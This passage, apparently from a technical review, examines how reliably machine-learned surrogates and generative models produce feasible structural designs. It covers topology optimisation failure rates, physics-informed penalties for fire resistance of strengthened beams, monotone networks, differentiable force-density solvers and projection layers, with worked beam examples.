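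These rates also vary a lot from one training run to the next. When Cieślak and Czyżewski retrained the energy-penalty network for PETG five times, the average share of false predictions was 20%, with a standard deviation of 45 percentage points. Five percentages can have that average and spread only if one is 100% and the other four are zero. The study's mechanical model is also much simpler than a finite element analysis or a drop test, so the study is better evidence about how to judge surrogates than about how often real lattices fail.

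### Generated layouts that use too much material

Generative models, which output whole designs, can exceed even a limit that is easy to calculate. In *EngiBench*, Felten, Apaza and colleagues (2025) trained three such models to produce two-dimensional layouts for beams and heat conductors. Each layout had a limit on how much of the available area it could fill. The table gives the average share of layouts that exceeded this limit, over ten training runs.

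| Model | Beams | Heat conductors |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial network, not given the limit | 94% | 96% |
| Adversarial network, given the limit | 68% | 75% |
| Diffusion model, given the limit | 99.8% | 100% |

Some violations are expected. Adding material makes a beam stiffer, so the best design uses all the volume allowed, and even a model with small, unbiased errors would exceed the limit about half the time. Rates well above half show that the models also tended to use too much material. The team trained only basic models, to demonstrate its software, and a more specialised model might do better.

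Felten and colleagues' formula counts any excess as a violation. But Chen and colleagues, whose model OAT3D generates three-dimensional structures, counted a volume failure only if the filled share of the space exceeded the target by more than ten percentage points. If the target is 5%, a structure can use three times the permitted material and still pass. Under this definition, almost none of OAT3D's structures failed on volume alone.

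The choice of tolerance matters even more when a design must match a value exactly. *GLUE* (2025), a study of generative models for systems with several parts, notes that designs meeting an equality constraint make up a vanishingly small part of the design space. A model that generates varied designs will almost never meet such a constraint exactly, so the failure rate depends on how large an error the researchers accept.

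### Learned topology optimisation

Other studies of generated layouts measure how well the structure performs, usually by its compliance. Compliance is the inverse of stiffness, so a structure with twice the compliance deforms twice as much under the same load.

*Optimize Any Topology* (Heyrani Nobari, Picard and colleagues, 2025) presents a two-dimensional predecessor of OAT3D and tests it on 5,000 problems with random loads and supports. It counts a layout as a failure if its compliance is more than twice that of a conventionally optimised one, and 39% failed. Often the model had put material slightly to one side of a load or support. Such a layout can look almost identical to the correct one, even though part of the load is unsupported.

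The same model had seemed far more reliable on an older set of problems with a single load and only 42 arrangements of supports. Its layouts for those problems had on average 1.7% more compliance than the conventional ones. The reported average on the harder problems is 8%, but this excludes the 39% of layouts that failed.

OAT3D shows a similar pattern in three dimensions. Chen and colleagues found that 42% of its structures failed a combined test of compliance, volume and whether the solver could analyse them. The failure rate was 21% for structures with one loaded region and 65% for those with seven or more.

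Conventional optimisation can repair most of these failures. Ten steps cut the failure rate of the two-dimensional model from 39% to 16%. For OAT3D, choosing the stiffer of two generated structures and then running 15 steps cut the rate from 42% to about 3%. Neither study set a limit on stress or deflection, so a structure that passes may still be too weak for its load.

Average compliance can also fail to reveal disconnected parts. *Transformer-based Topology Optimization* (2025) compares six sets of results, with floating material in 5.5% to 85.6% of layouts. Two of the sets have similar average compliance errors, 4.4% and 5.1%, but floating material appears in 5.5% of layouts in one and 48.6% in the other. *Latent Space Diffusion for Topology Optimization* (2025) reports floating material in 7.4% of layouts from another diffusion model.

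Counts like these may be too low, because some faults are hard for software to find. *Censored Sampling for Topology Design* (2025) distinguishes isolated islands of material from parts that are broken or only weakly attached, and notes that the latter are harder to detect automatically. *eCNNTO* (2026) shows an example from an earlier learned method, in which parts of a beam touch only at the corners of two square cells. A program may count such parts as joined, depending on how it defines a connection, but in a real beam the joint would have no width and could not carry the load. A second example contains areas of intermediate density, which are neither solid nor empty and have no direct equivalent in a part made of one material.

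### Buildings and bridges

Failure rates for whole buildings are much harder to find. The field is young. Mergos (2022) described *Surrogate-based optimum design of 3D reinforced concrete building frames to Eurocodes* as the first work to apply a full surrogate-based optimisation algorithm to such frames.

Getun, Ivanchenko and colleagues used a neural network to optimise a reinforced concrete building frame and then verified the ten best designs. The predicted costs were off by at most 2.1%, but an accurate cost does not show that a frame is feasible. The 380 mm timber beam in the earlier example sags too far, even though its cost is easy to calculate exactly.

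Some searches end with feasible designs, such as the bridge girders that Røstum and colleagues optimised, which met all nine constraints checked. Because the algorithm simulated each candidate and could discard any that failed, this result shows that the whole procedure works, but not how often the surrogate was wrong.

A surrogate can also save work without making the final result worse. In *Topology optimization of periodic lattice structures for specified mechanical properties* (2024), a search assisted by a neural network skipped many structural analyses and still found lattices about as stiff as those from a search without the network. The comparison counted only lattices that strictly met the volume limit.

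### Why there is no single failure rate

Across these studies, failures become more frequent as the task gets harder, whether because there is less material, more loads or more constraints. Good average accuracy does not guarantee a low failure rate. A few steps with the real solver remove many of the failures.

The reported rates cannot sensibly be averaged because success and failure are defined differently across studies. In the ship study, a design fails if it breaks any of 25 rules, while in topology optimisation failure usually means that compliance has doubled. *GenISys* (2026), which generates designs for ship systems, counts only designs that meet both its engineering constraints and a cost target, so a sound but expensive design does not count as a success.

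The rates also refer to different groups of designs. The ship study checked every hold the search produced, the lattice study counted failures only among designs the network had predicted to be feasible, and the concrete frame study checked the ten best designs. A failure rate also means little without the rate expected from choosing designs at random. For carbon-fibre nylon lattices, 40% of the designs predicted to be feasible failed, whereas 87% of all candidates for that material were infeasible, so random choice would have been far worse.

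Even for a single model, the failure rate can vary widely with the choice of test problems. OAT3D's failure rate was about 72% on the problems that allowed the least material, but only 5.6% on 71 problems that had a single loaded point and allowed more material. Its overall rate of 42% depends on the mix of problems in the test set, and an engineer's own projects will have a different mix.

A low failure rate can also come from a lack of variety. When Felten and colleagues generated aircraft wing sections, simulations failed for 30% of the shapes from a basic adversarial network and 3.4% of the shapes from a diffusion model. But the diffusion model kept producing nearly the same shape, so if one could be simulated, the others probably could too.

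The best model in one study may not be the best in another. *PhysicsBench* (Lee, Jeong and Kang, 2026) ranked 66 models on seven engineering tasks. In six of the tasks, the top model changed with the amount of training data.

An engineer who needs a failure rate for a particular project has to measure it by applying the real checks to a sample of the designs the search returns. If ten independent designs all pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence), and lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 passes with no failures. Designs from one search tend to resemble each other, so 300 of them may provide less evidence than 300 independent designs would.

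## Does training a model on physical rules make it obey them?

An ordinary surrogate learns only from examples, so it can predict that a beam will sag more if it is made deeper. Many researchers therefore add known physical rules to the training as soft constraints, which penalise the model for breaking them. Physics-informed neural networks, whose rules are usually equations, are the best-known example. The penalties can make violations much rarer, but they don't guarantee that the trained model will obey the rules for any particular design.

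### How the penalties work

Take a network that predicts the sag of the 6 m timber beam. Training adjusts the network's internal weights, θ, to make a total loss as small as possible:

L(θ) = L_data + λ₁P_equation + λ₂P_slope + λ₃P_bound

L_data is the mean squared error on the training examples. Each P is the average violation of one rule over a set of designs, and each λ sets the weight of that rule relative to the fit to the data.

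To define the equation penalty, suppose the network predicts the deflection v̂(z) at every distance z along the beam. In simple beam theory, the true deflection satisfies EI v⁗ = w, where v⁗ is its fourth derivative. The residual is r(z) = EI v̂⁗(z) − w, and P_equation is the average of r² over points along the beam.

The slope penalty uses the fact that a deeper beam sags less. If ŷ is the predicted sag at midspan and d the depth, then ∂ŷ/∂d should never be positive, so

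P_slope = (1/n) Σ max(0, ∂ŷᵢ/∂d)

Only slopes with the wrong sign add to the penalty, each by its size. *DIM* (2025) squares each violation, so a single large one counts for more than several small ones with the same total. The bound penalty also counts only violations. Sag under a downward load cannot be negative, so P_bound is the average of max(0, −ŷᵢ).

The software finds the slopes by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to the network's own arithmetic. For a network with a single neuron,

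ŷ = a·s(b·d + c), so ∂ŷ/∂d = a·b·s′(b·d + c)

Here a, b and c are weights and s is a fixed curve. The result is the network's exact slope, and computing it takes no extra simulations. The slope is also a formula in the weights, so the software can differentiate it again with respect to a, b and c to find how to change them to reduce the penalty. A real network has thousands of weights, but the procedure is the same.

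### Why a low penalty is no guarantee

The penalty is an average over the designs at which the software evaluates it. Suppose the training set contains 31 timber beams, one for every 10 mm of depth from 300 to 600 mm. The network predicts the sag of all 31 exactly, and its slope has the right sign at each of them, so both the data loss and the slope penalty are zero. But between the training depths of 380 and 390 mm, the predicted sag dips to 19.9 mm at 384 mm and returns to the true curve at 388 mm. An optimiser set to find the shallowest beam that meets the sag limit will return 384 mm, where the true sag is 21.3 mm.

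Evaluating the slope at every depth would reveal the dip, but the average penalty would still be small, because the average wrong-signed slope over the whole range is only about 2% of the average true slope. With fifteen design variables, nobody can evaluate the slope at every combination of values. *A mathematical certification for positivity conditions in Neural Networks* (2024) notes that a slope penalty can be expected to work only near the points where it is applied in training.

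### Fire resistance of strengthened concrete beams

Builders often strengthen concrete beams by gluing sheets of fibre-reinforced plastic to them. The glue typically softens between 60 and 120 °C, so the beams need insulation against fire. In *Physics-guided neural network with an asymmetric safety loss for fire resistance prediction*, Poudel and Kandel (2026) trained networks to predict how many minutes such a beam survives a standard fire before it fails in bending. Their data came from 21,386 finite element simulations, with 17 variables for each beam.

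Six of the rules restrict the direction in which predicted fire resistance can change. It must not fall when the insulation gets thicker, when it covers more of the beam's sides, or when the glue tolerates more heat. It must not rise when the insulation conducts heat better, or when the load or the load ratio increases. The load ratio is the bending moment on the beam as a percentage of its strength when cold. Under two other rules, fire resistance cannot be negative, and a heated beam cannot be stronger than it was when cold.

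The ninth rule covers beams loaded more heavily than any in the training data. A beam loaded to its full cold strength (a load ratio of 100%) fails almost as soon as a fire starts, but no simulated beam had a load ratio above about 73.5%. Poudel and Kandel therefore copied each batch of training beams, replaced the load ratios with random values between 100% and 150%, and penalised predicted failure times above 5 minutes or below zero. These artificial cases need no simulation because the rule already sets the range of acceptable failure times.

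A network can satisfy all six slope rules by predicting the same fire resistance for every beam, but such a network is useless. Training tended towards this result when all the penalties applied from the start, so the researchers phased them in over the first 30 passes through the data.

They also replaced the ordinary squared error with an asymmetric loss:

loss = w(ŷ − y)², with w = 0.8 if ŷ > y and w = 0.2 otherwise

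Overestimating fire resistance is unsafe, so the loss function here penalizes it four times as heavily as underestimating it by the same amount. This makes unsafe errors less common, but not by a factor of four. If the errors are normally distributed, the loss is smallest when every prediction is about 0.55 standard deviations below the average outcome, which leaves 29% of predictions too high. Poudel and Kandel measured 30%, compared with 49% for a plain network. A penalty ratio of 19 to 1 reduced the share to 14%, but R² fell to 0.53.

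They trained four versions of the network, five times each, to separate the effect of the rules from that of the asymmetric loss. They also tested XGBoost, a widely used method that adds up the predictions of many decision trees.

| Model | R² on test beams | Unsafe predictions | Physics violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.870 | 49% | 67.7% |
| XGBoost | 0.912 | not reported | 55.3% |
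| Network with rules only | 0.877 | 49% | 16.4% |
| Network with asymmetric loss only | 0.793 | 30% | 36.7% |
| Network with both | 0.797 | 30% | 6.6% |

The physics violation rate is the share of beams for which the model breaks at least one slope rule in a standard test. XGBoost was the most accurate model but broke a rule for more than half of the beams.

Training on the physical rules cut the violation rate by about three quarters, to 16.4%, at the same accuracy as the plain network. Adding the asymmetric loss cut it further, to 6.6%, but lowered R² to about 0.80. The study's abstract reports the 6.6% alongside an R² of 0.877, but the two figures come from different networks.

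Neither change reduced the largest unsafe error on the test beams. This error averaged about 263 minutes for both the plain network and the network with both changes, in a dataset where no beam lasted longer than 300 minutes. The slope rules limit how predictions change from one beam to the next, and a prediction can be hours too high without breaking any of them.

The benefits were clearer for 1,058 heavily loaded beams that the researchers had excluded from training. Unsafe predictions fell from 40% to 16%, and the average worst unsafe error fell from 144 to 81 minutes. The rules alone did not reduce this worst error. These beams also suit the method, because the limit-state rule lowers predictions as the load ratio rises. However, the method also reduced R² from 0.42 to 0.22.

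### The physics violation rate

To calculate the rate, Poudel and Kandel take each of the six variables in turn and raise it by a quarter of its standard deviation in the training data, leaving the other 16 variables unchanged. A beam violates a rule if its predicted fire resistance moves in the impossible direction by more than 0.5 minutes. For a variable j that should increase fire resistance, the condition for a violation is

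ŷ(x + 0.25σⱼeⱼ) − ŷ(x) < −0.5 minutes

where eⱼ means that only variable j changes. The overall rate is the percentage of beams that violate at least one of the six rules.

The standard deviation of insulation thickness is 10.5 mm, so the test adds about 2.6 mm. Suppose a model predicts 120.0 minutes of fire resistance for a beam with 25.0 mm of insulation and 118.8 minutes with 27.6 mm. The prediction falls by 1.2 minutes, so the beam counts as a violation. An optimiser with a two-hour minimum would accept the thinner insulation and reject the thicker. If the second prediction were 119.7 minutes, the fall of 0.3 minutes would be within the tolerance.

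The test uses a finite step because decision trees' predictions change in jumps, which makes their slope zero almost everywhere. It needs only predictions, so engineers can also use it to audit a finished model of any type. The absolute rate depends on the step and tolerance, so rates are comparable only between models tested with the same settings.

A low violation rate can also mean that a model does not respond to the input at all. On the heavily loaded beams, XGBoost never broke the load-ratio rule, because its trees give the same prediction for every load ratio above the highest one in their training data.

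The rule on load is also open to question. The test raises the load but keeps the load ratio fixed, which normally means that the beam is stronger as well as more heavily loaded. Such a beam may not fail sooner, so some of the plain network's violations of this rule (19.5% of beams) may be correct predictions.

Even a 6.6% violation rate may be too high for a design search. If an optimiser compares ten unrelated beams, the model has about a 50% chance of breaking a rule for at least one. Poudel and Kandel did not run an optimiser, so their study does not measure how many optimised designs would fail.

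### Impossible data and real furnace tests

The rules apply only to the network's output, so they don't correct errors in its input. In 793 of the simulations (3.7%), the insulation has a negative thickness, as low as −2.03 mm. Poudel and Kandel attribute this to the way the dataset was generated, and kept these records so that their results would refer to the original data. An optimiser that took its lower limit for thickness from this dataset could propose a beam with a negative insulation thickness.

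The simulations also cover a narrow range of materials. Their steel has a yield strength of 414 to 460 MPa, whereas the 50 real beams in the researchers' blind test had steel of 364 to 591 MPa. Steel strength was out of range for 43 of the 50 beams, and every beam had at least one variable out of range.

For this test, the researchers added a deployment guard, which moves any input outside the training range to the nearest value inside it. For example, the guard replaces a beam's steel strength of 591 MPa with 460 MPa. The table shows the largest overestimate of fire resistance with and without the guard.

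| Model | Worst unsafe error, no guard (min) | Worst unsafe error, with guard (min) | Unsafe predictions with guard (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 618.2 | 210.2 | 18 |
| Network with rules only | 773.4 | 145.4 | 19 |
| Network with asymmetric loss only | 680.2 | 104.6 | 15 |
| Network with both | 325.0 | 31.7 | 13 |
| XGBoost | 60.8 | 60.8 | 23 |

With the guard, the full method cut the worst unsafe error from 210.2 to 31.7 minutes. Without the guard, even the full method overestimated one beam's fire resistance by more than five hours, and the network trained with only the rules did worse than the plain network. Most of the beams were out of range in steel strength, which none of the six slope rules covers, so the rules could not control the predictions there.

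The full network's predictions for these beams were conservative but inaccurate. With the guard, it underestimated fire resistance by 37 minutes on average, and its R² was −0.08, slightly worse than always predicting the average of the 50 results. Its R² was higher, at 0.38, on seven beams that were only moderately out of range. Each worst-case figure depends on a single beam, and the study does not report how much these results vary between training runs.

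### Equations that wrong designs also satisfy

If a beam's deflection v(z) satisfies EI v⁗ = w, then so does v(z) + 50 mm, which describes a beam hanging 50 mm below its supports. The equation alone cannot exclude this answer, so training also needs data or a rule that holds the beam in place at its supports.

In *Design of continuous structures using physics informed neural networks*, Gallet and Smyl (2024) met a similar difficulty with steel beams that run over many supports. Their networks choose the cross-section of one span from the lengths and loads of that span and up to five neighbours on each side. One version also predicts the rotation at each end of the span and how much of the span's strength is used. Stiffness equations connect all these quantities, so an engineer can calculate how well a new prediction satisfies the equations without knowing the right answer. The researchers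 hoped a small mismatch would indicate an accurate prediction.

They trained this version on 700,000 examples with different penalty weights. For the larger of two networks, the results on new beams were:

| Penalty weight λ | Average error in section properties | Average mismatch with the equations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% | about 11,000% |
| 0.1 | 1.4% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 7.6% | 0.7% |
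| 1,000 | 209% | 0.2% |

Giving the equations a small weight in training made the predictions far more consistent with them, but no more accurate. The largest weight made the predictions almost perfectly consistent with the equations but badly wrong. An oversized beam obeys the laws of mechanics just as an efficient one does, so the equations do not identify the right section.

Across all the weights and both network sizes, the mismatch explained at most 12% of the variation in the prediction error (R² = 0.12), so it is a poor warning of a bad design. This may be partly because the chosen equations describe each span separately from its neighbours and assume full load on every span, which Gallet and Smyl note is never the critical arrangement.

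In a simpler version that did not predict the extra quantities, a penalty weight of 0.1 cut the smaller network's error from 6.6% to 5.4%. The larger network, which was already more accurate, did not improve.

### A rule that holds beyond the data

Concrete gets stronger under pressure from the sides. In *Physics-Informed Gaussian Process Regression for the Constitutive Modeling of Concrete*, Li, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested whether a Kriging model would learn this from laboratory data at four pressures between 7 and 34 MPa.

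Trained without any physical rules, the model wrongly predicted that concrete weakens as the pressure rises beyond 34 MPa, and at 39 MPa its R² was −3.7. Adding eight simulated datasets raised the average R² over the pressures checked from 0.49 to 0.98. Even then, its predictions reliably followed the pressure rule only close to its data.

The team then fitted a constrained model to the four laboratory datasets alone. At selected points, they required the probability of a wrong-signed slope to be at most 2.5%. Kriging gives each slope a mean and a standard deviation, so the mean must be at least 1.96 standard deviations above zero. This condition is stricter than an ordinary penalty because a better fit cannot compensate for breaking it, but it applies only at the selected points.

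The constrained model obeyed the rule with 95% confidence almost everywhere. Its R² averaged 0.88 and was 0.75 at 39 MPa. At 6 MPa, the lowest pressure evaluated, its R² was 0.60, compared with 0.78 for the unconstrained model fitted to the same four datasets. By 8 MPa, the constrained model was more accurate.

At pressures other than the four tested, the team scored the models against an established concrete model, which had also produced the simulated data. The 0.98 therefore partly reflects training and testing on the same source. The comparison still shows that a model can become much more accurate without obeying a rule beyond its data.

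A rule can also be wrong outside the conditions it was meant for. A second rule in the study requires concrete to keep weakening as it deforms beyond its peak strength. At very high pressures, the concrete's pores can collapse and it may harden again, so Li and colleagues restrict the rule to moderate pressures.

### A penalty for flexible domes

Some physical penalties express a preference instead of a law. *A Physics-Informed Design Generator for Long-Span Reticulated Domes* (2026) describes a network that takes 12 project conditions, such as span and load, and proposes six design values, such as the dome's rise and grid spacing. It learned from about 100,000 designs that an optimiser had chosen for their low predicted steel weight. The training also penalised an estimate of compliance:

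C = ½ fᵀK⁻¹f

Here f is the load and K is the stiffness of a simplified dome that can deform in only three ways. The penalty is lower for stiffer domes, but a flexible dome also obeys the laws of mechanics. The formula includes no threshold for an acceptable dome.

The penalty helped most when data were scarce. With 5% of the training data, the network trained with the penalty had 31% of a plain network's error in reproducing the optimised design values. In one case study, the dome it designed needed 986 tonnes of steel, 21% less than a conventional design for the same conditions. The study does not report a plain network's design for that case, so it is unclear whether the penalty produced the saving.

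The penalty does not enforce limits on stress or deflection, and it leaves out buckling, which can govern the design of a long-span dome. The team presents the network as a tool for preliminary design and calls for a full finite element analysis and code checks before anyone builds from its output.

### Checking the rule after training

Checking a trained network over its whole input range can turn a soft constraint into a guarantee. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) trains a network with a slope penalty and then tests whether the slope has the wrong sign anywhere in that range. If it does, the method raises the penalty weight and retrains the network. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022), which applies a similar procedure to credit scoring, stresses that checking only the points in the dataset can miss violations elsewhere.

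Other methods train the network on its own violations. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) searches for cases where the network breaks the rule and includes them in training. *A mathematical certification for positivity conditions in Neural Networks* applies the penalty wherever its check finds a violation, then tries to certify the network again.

The check can take a lot of computing time, and the network may fail it. An alternative is to choose a form of model that cannot break the rule.

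Passing the check certifies a network only for the rule and input range that the check covered. The surrogate that underestimates the timber beam's sag by 8% would pass because it has the right slope at every depth, but the 382 mm beam it recommends would still sag too far.

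## Which physical rules can be guaranteed by construction?

An engineer can build a rule into a model as a hard constraint instead of checking the trained model for violations. Every output then obeys the rule, however badly the training went. Researchers use four main methods: model forms whose output can only rise, or only fall, as an input increases; networks that end in a mechanics solver; projection of the output onto known equations; and design grammars that assemble structures from permitted steps. Each method works only for certain rules, and none guarantees that the output is accurate.

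### Models that can only rise or fall

A network will always predict less sag for a deeper beam if its weights have the right signs. Take the single-neuron network from the discussion of slope penalties, but let the depth d enter with a minus sign:

ŷ = a·s(c − b·d), so ∂ŷ/∂d = −a·b·s′(c − b·d)

If a and b are positive and the fixed curve s only rises, this slope can never be positive. The software can keep the weights positive by training two unrestricted numbers, α and β, and setting a = e^α and b = e^β. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) uses exponentials the same way in a larger model, which is monotone (its output moves in only one direction) for all parameter values.

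The argument extends to any number of layers, as *A Complement to Neural Networks for Anisotropic Inelasticity at Finite Strains* (2025) explains. If no weight is negative, raising an input cannot lower any of the sums in the first layer. An increasing activation function then cannot lower that layer's outputs, and the same holds in every later layer. According to *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026), monotone networks date back to 1997, and later versions can restrict some inputs and leave others unrestricted.

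For the timber beam, this guarantee limits how far an optimiser's design can exceed the 20 mm sag limit. The penalised network in the earlier example was exact at every 10 mm of depth, but its prediction dipped below the limit at 384 mm. A monotone network with the same exact predictions cannot dip in this way. It predicts 20.3 mm of sag at 390 mm and at least that much for any shallower beam, so the optimiser can only accept beams deeper than 390 mm, which exceed the limit by at most 0.3 mm. The guarantee gives weaker protection when there are more variables, because monotonicity does not determine whether a deep, narrow beam sags more than a shallow, wide one.

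These guarantees make a network less flexible. Many networks use an activation that is zero for negative inputs and a straight line for positive ones. With non-negative weights, such a network can produce only curves that keep the same slope or get steeper, so it cannot fit the way a concrete beam's strength levels off as steel is added. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) notes that an earlier proof that networks with non-negative weights can fit any monotone function required a step-shaped activation and at least four layers. The usual methods of setting initial weights may also fail. A monotone model may also need more features, but *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* proves that, under certain conditions, it needs at most twice as many.

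This method can't be used if the direction of an effect can change. Moving a bridge pier shortens one span and lengthens the next, so the highest steel stress may first fall and then rise. The rule must also be true, and Poudel and Kandel's rule on load may not always hold. A monotone model would apply a false rule to every beam, whereas data can outweigh a penalty based on one.

### A mechanics solver inside the network

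Restricting the signs of weights cannot make forces balance, because balance depends on many outputs at once. A network can instead predict quantities from which a solver calculates a balanced shape. For structures made of pin-jointed bars, these quantities are the force densities, the ratios of force to length (q) in the earlier equilibrium equation. If they are known, that equation gives the position of a single free joint directly:

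x = (p + Σⱼ qⱼxⱼ) / Σⱼ qⱼ

Here p is the load on the joint and xⱼ are the positions of its neighbours. Suppose a joint carries 12 kN and hangs by two bars from supports 8 m apart. If both bars have a force density of 2 kN/m, the joint is midway between the supports and 3 m below them. Each bar is 5 m long and carries 10 kN, with a vertical component of 6 kN.

If the network predicts 3 and 2 kN/m instead, the joint is 3.2 m from the first support and 2.4 m below it. The bars now carry 7.2 and 4.8 kN vertically, which still adds up to 12 kN. An error by the network changes the shape, but the forces at the joint still balance.

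*Real-Time Design of Architectural Structures with Differentiable Mechanics and Neural Networks* (Pastrana, Medina and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to masonry shells and cable-net towers. A designer supplies a target shape, the network outputs a force density for every bar, and the solver returns a balanced shape. The network's last layer produces only positive numbers, which are then multiplied by +1 for bars in tension or −1 for bars in compression. Because masonry is weak in tension, every bar in a masonry shell is given −1, so the shell contains only compression.

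The solver is differentiable, so the software can calculate how each force density affects the shape and adjust the network's weights accordingly. Training compares the balanced shape with the target, so it needs no examples of correct force densities.

The shells had 100 joints and 180 bars on a grid 10 units wide, with fixed edges, and carried only their own weight. The towers had 335 joints and 656 bars, forming two cable nets joined by a compression ring. The team also trained a plain network and a physics-informed one, which had a penalty for unbalanced forces. Both used a second learned network in place of the solver. A fourth method used the solver to optimise the force densities for each target separately. The table gives averages over 100 test targets for each task.

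| Method | Shells: shape error | Shells: unbalanced force | Shells: time (ms) | Towers: shape error | Towers: unbalanced force | Towers: time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.5 | 104.3 | 0.3 | 7.5 | 45.8 | 0.5 |
| Physics-informed network | 3.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 7.4 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Network with solver | 3.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Separate optimisation | 0.8 | 0 | 5,570 | 0.3 | 0 | 1,686 |

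The shape error sums the differences between actual and target coordinates for the shells but the squared differences for the towers, so its values cannot be compared between the two tasks.

On the towers, the network with the solver matched the targets far better than the other two networks. On the shells, the plain network matched the targets about twice as closely as the network with the solver, although the study's abstract reports that the network with the solver is more accurate than fully neural alternatives. But the plain network's shells could not stand, because their unbalanced force was about twice the weight of a whole shell.

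The physics-informed network came much closer to balance, with an unbalanced force of about 1% of the weight. To show that this is still dangerous, the team calculates that 1 kN of unbalanced force would accelerate a 10 m² shell at 2 m/s². However, if the grid units are metres, a shell covering the full grid would be about ten times heavier and would accelerate at only 0.2 m/s². A real shell also has some thickness, so the forces can take a slightly different path, and the team did not build any of the physics-informed designs. A heavier penalty did not solve the problem, because at the highest weight tried, the unbalanced force on the shells fell to 0.3 but the shape error rose to 92.

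The solver's guarantee also held outside the training distribution. Pastrana and colleagues trained the shell networks only on symmetric shapes and tested them on asymmetric ones. The physics-informed network's unbalanced force grew about tenfold. The network with the solver still had zero unbalanced force, and its shape error was 2.5 times lower. The team built one of its asymmetric designs as a tabletop model from unglued bricks, and it stood. That design had a shape error of 16.6, more than five times the average for symmetric targets.

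The solver slowed training, especially for the towers, where training took 13.5 minutes on a laptop instead of just over 2. Mixing tension and compression can also make the equations unstable. If the force densities in the two-bar example are 2 and −2 kN/m, their sum is zero and the joint has no balanced position. For the towers, the team had to impose a minimum force density and limit the size of the training steps.

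A solver can also magnify small errors if the network has not trained with it. Bleker and colleagues tested this by encoding known bridges and rebuilding them from the predicted force densities. Every rebuilt bridge was in balance, but the joints were on average 2.96 m from their original positions. The correction step described earlier reduced this distance to 0.61 m. That step can leave a small residual force, which a final run of the solver can remove.

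The guarantee covers only what the solver calculates. The shells balance under their own weight, but snow on one side would require different forces, and perhaps bending, which the bar model leaves out. The network also works for only one pattern of connections, so the team has to retrain it if the grid changes.

For continuous solids such as walls, a network can predict a smooth function φ, known as a stress potential, and obtain the stresses by differentiating it. In two dimensions:

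σxx = ∂²φ/∂y², σyy = ∂²φ/∂x², σxy = −∂²φ/∂x∂y

If we ignore the wall's own weight, horizontal balance requires ∂σxx/∂x + ∂σxy/∂y = 0. The two terms cancel for any smooth φ because the order of differentiation does not matter. *An approach to encode divergence-free stress fields in neural approximations* (2026) builds stress potentials into neural networks to enforce this balance.

*Equilibrium Conserving Neural Operators for Super-Resolution Learning* (2025) also guarantees symmetric stresses. Moment balance requires this symmetry, which an earlier method did not ensure. Predictions with such guarantees still need checking. *Structure-Preserving Learning Improves Geometry Generalization in Neural PDEs* (2026), which also builds physical structure into its models, advises validating predictions with trusted numerical methods before any safety-critical use.

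### Projection onto known equations

A projection layer replaces a prediction with the nearest one that satisfies a set of equations. For linear equations, Ay = b, the correction is a formula:

y = ŷ − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹(Aŷ − b)

Here ŷ is the raw prediction and Aŷ − b is the amount by which it misses each equation.

For example, a uniform beam on three level supports has two 6 m spans and carries 5 kN/m, or 60 kN in total. A network predicts support reactions of 11, 36 and 10 kN, which add up to 57 kN. The smallest correction that restores vertical balance adds 1 kN to each, giving 12, 37 and 11 kN. The beam would still rotate, because the loads on the two spans have equal and opposite moments about the middle support, so the two end reactions must be equal. Enforcing this as well changes both end reactions to their average, 11.5 kN.

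| | Left (kN) | Middle (kN) | Right (kN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw prediction | 11 | 36 | 10 |
| With vertical balance | 12 | 37 | 11 |
| With moment balance too | 11.5 | 37 | 11.5 |
| True values | 11.25 | 37.5 | 11.25 |

The corrected reactions obey both laws exactly and are still wrong. Any reactions of the form R, 60 − 2R, R would balance, because equilibrium alone does not determine the forces in this beam. The missing condition is that the middle support does not move. Without that support, the beam would sag by 5wS⁴/(384EI), where S is its full length of 12 m, and the middle reaction R₂ has to push it back up by the same amount:

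R₂S³/(48EI) = 5wS⁴/(384EI), so R₂ = 5wS/8 = 37.5 kN

Adding this third equation would give the exact answer, but the network would then contribute nothing.

The projection made the reactions more accurate overall. Their distance from the true values (the square root of the summed squared errors) fell from 1.97 to 0.61 kN. Projecting onto linear equations that the true values satisfy can never increase this distance.

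The correction can, however, turn a safe error into an unsafe one. The largest moment in the beam, over the middle support, is 90 − 6R kN·m, where R is an end reaction. Its true value is 22.5 kN·m. The raw left reaction of 11 kN gives 24 kN·m, which is an overestimate, but the corrected 11.5 kN gives 21 kN·m, which is about 7% too low.

This might not cause a ductile steel beam to collapse. By the lower-bound theorem of plasticity, a ductile structure will stand if some balanced set of forces stays within its strength everywhere. The engineer still has to check the strength, and the theorem does not apply to brittle materials or to limits on sag and cracking.

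Much current research aims to extend projection beyond this simple case:

- **Linear equations.** *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) applied a direct formula to a distillation process with nine outputs and four linear equations. The simulated training data already satisfied these equations almost perfectly. Laboratory data may not, and projection could then pull predictions away from the measurements.
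- **Nonlinear equations.** *PL-KKT-hPINN* (2026) extends a fixed layer for linear equations to nonlinear ones by approximating them piece by piece with linear equations.
- **Inequalities.** Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2025), in *Pinet*, alternate between correcting the equations and the limits. The equations hold whenever the process stops, but the limits hold exactly only after infinitely many steps.
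- **Constraints that depend on the input.** *CAffNet* (2026) guarantees such constraints if they are linear in the output, even if some are redundant or they outnumber the outputs.

Grontas and colleagues tested their method on mathematical problems with up to 1,000 variables and 1,000 constraints. They counted a solution as optimal if it violated no constraint by more than 0.001 and its objective value was within 5% of the best known. Their network met both criteria in the vast majority of cases, while an earlier method, DC3, violated constraints by large amounts on the biggest problems. They recommend training with the projection in place, because adding it afterwards can give poor results. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) cautions that the effect of constraint layers on the quality of the final solution is less well understood, particularly if they change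 the raw output a lot.

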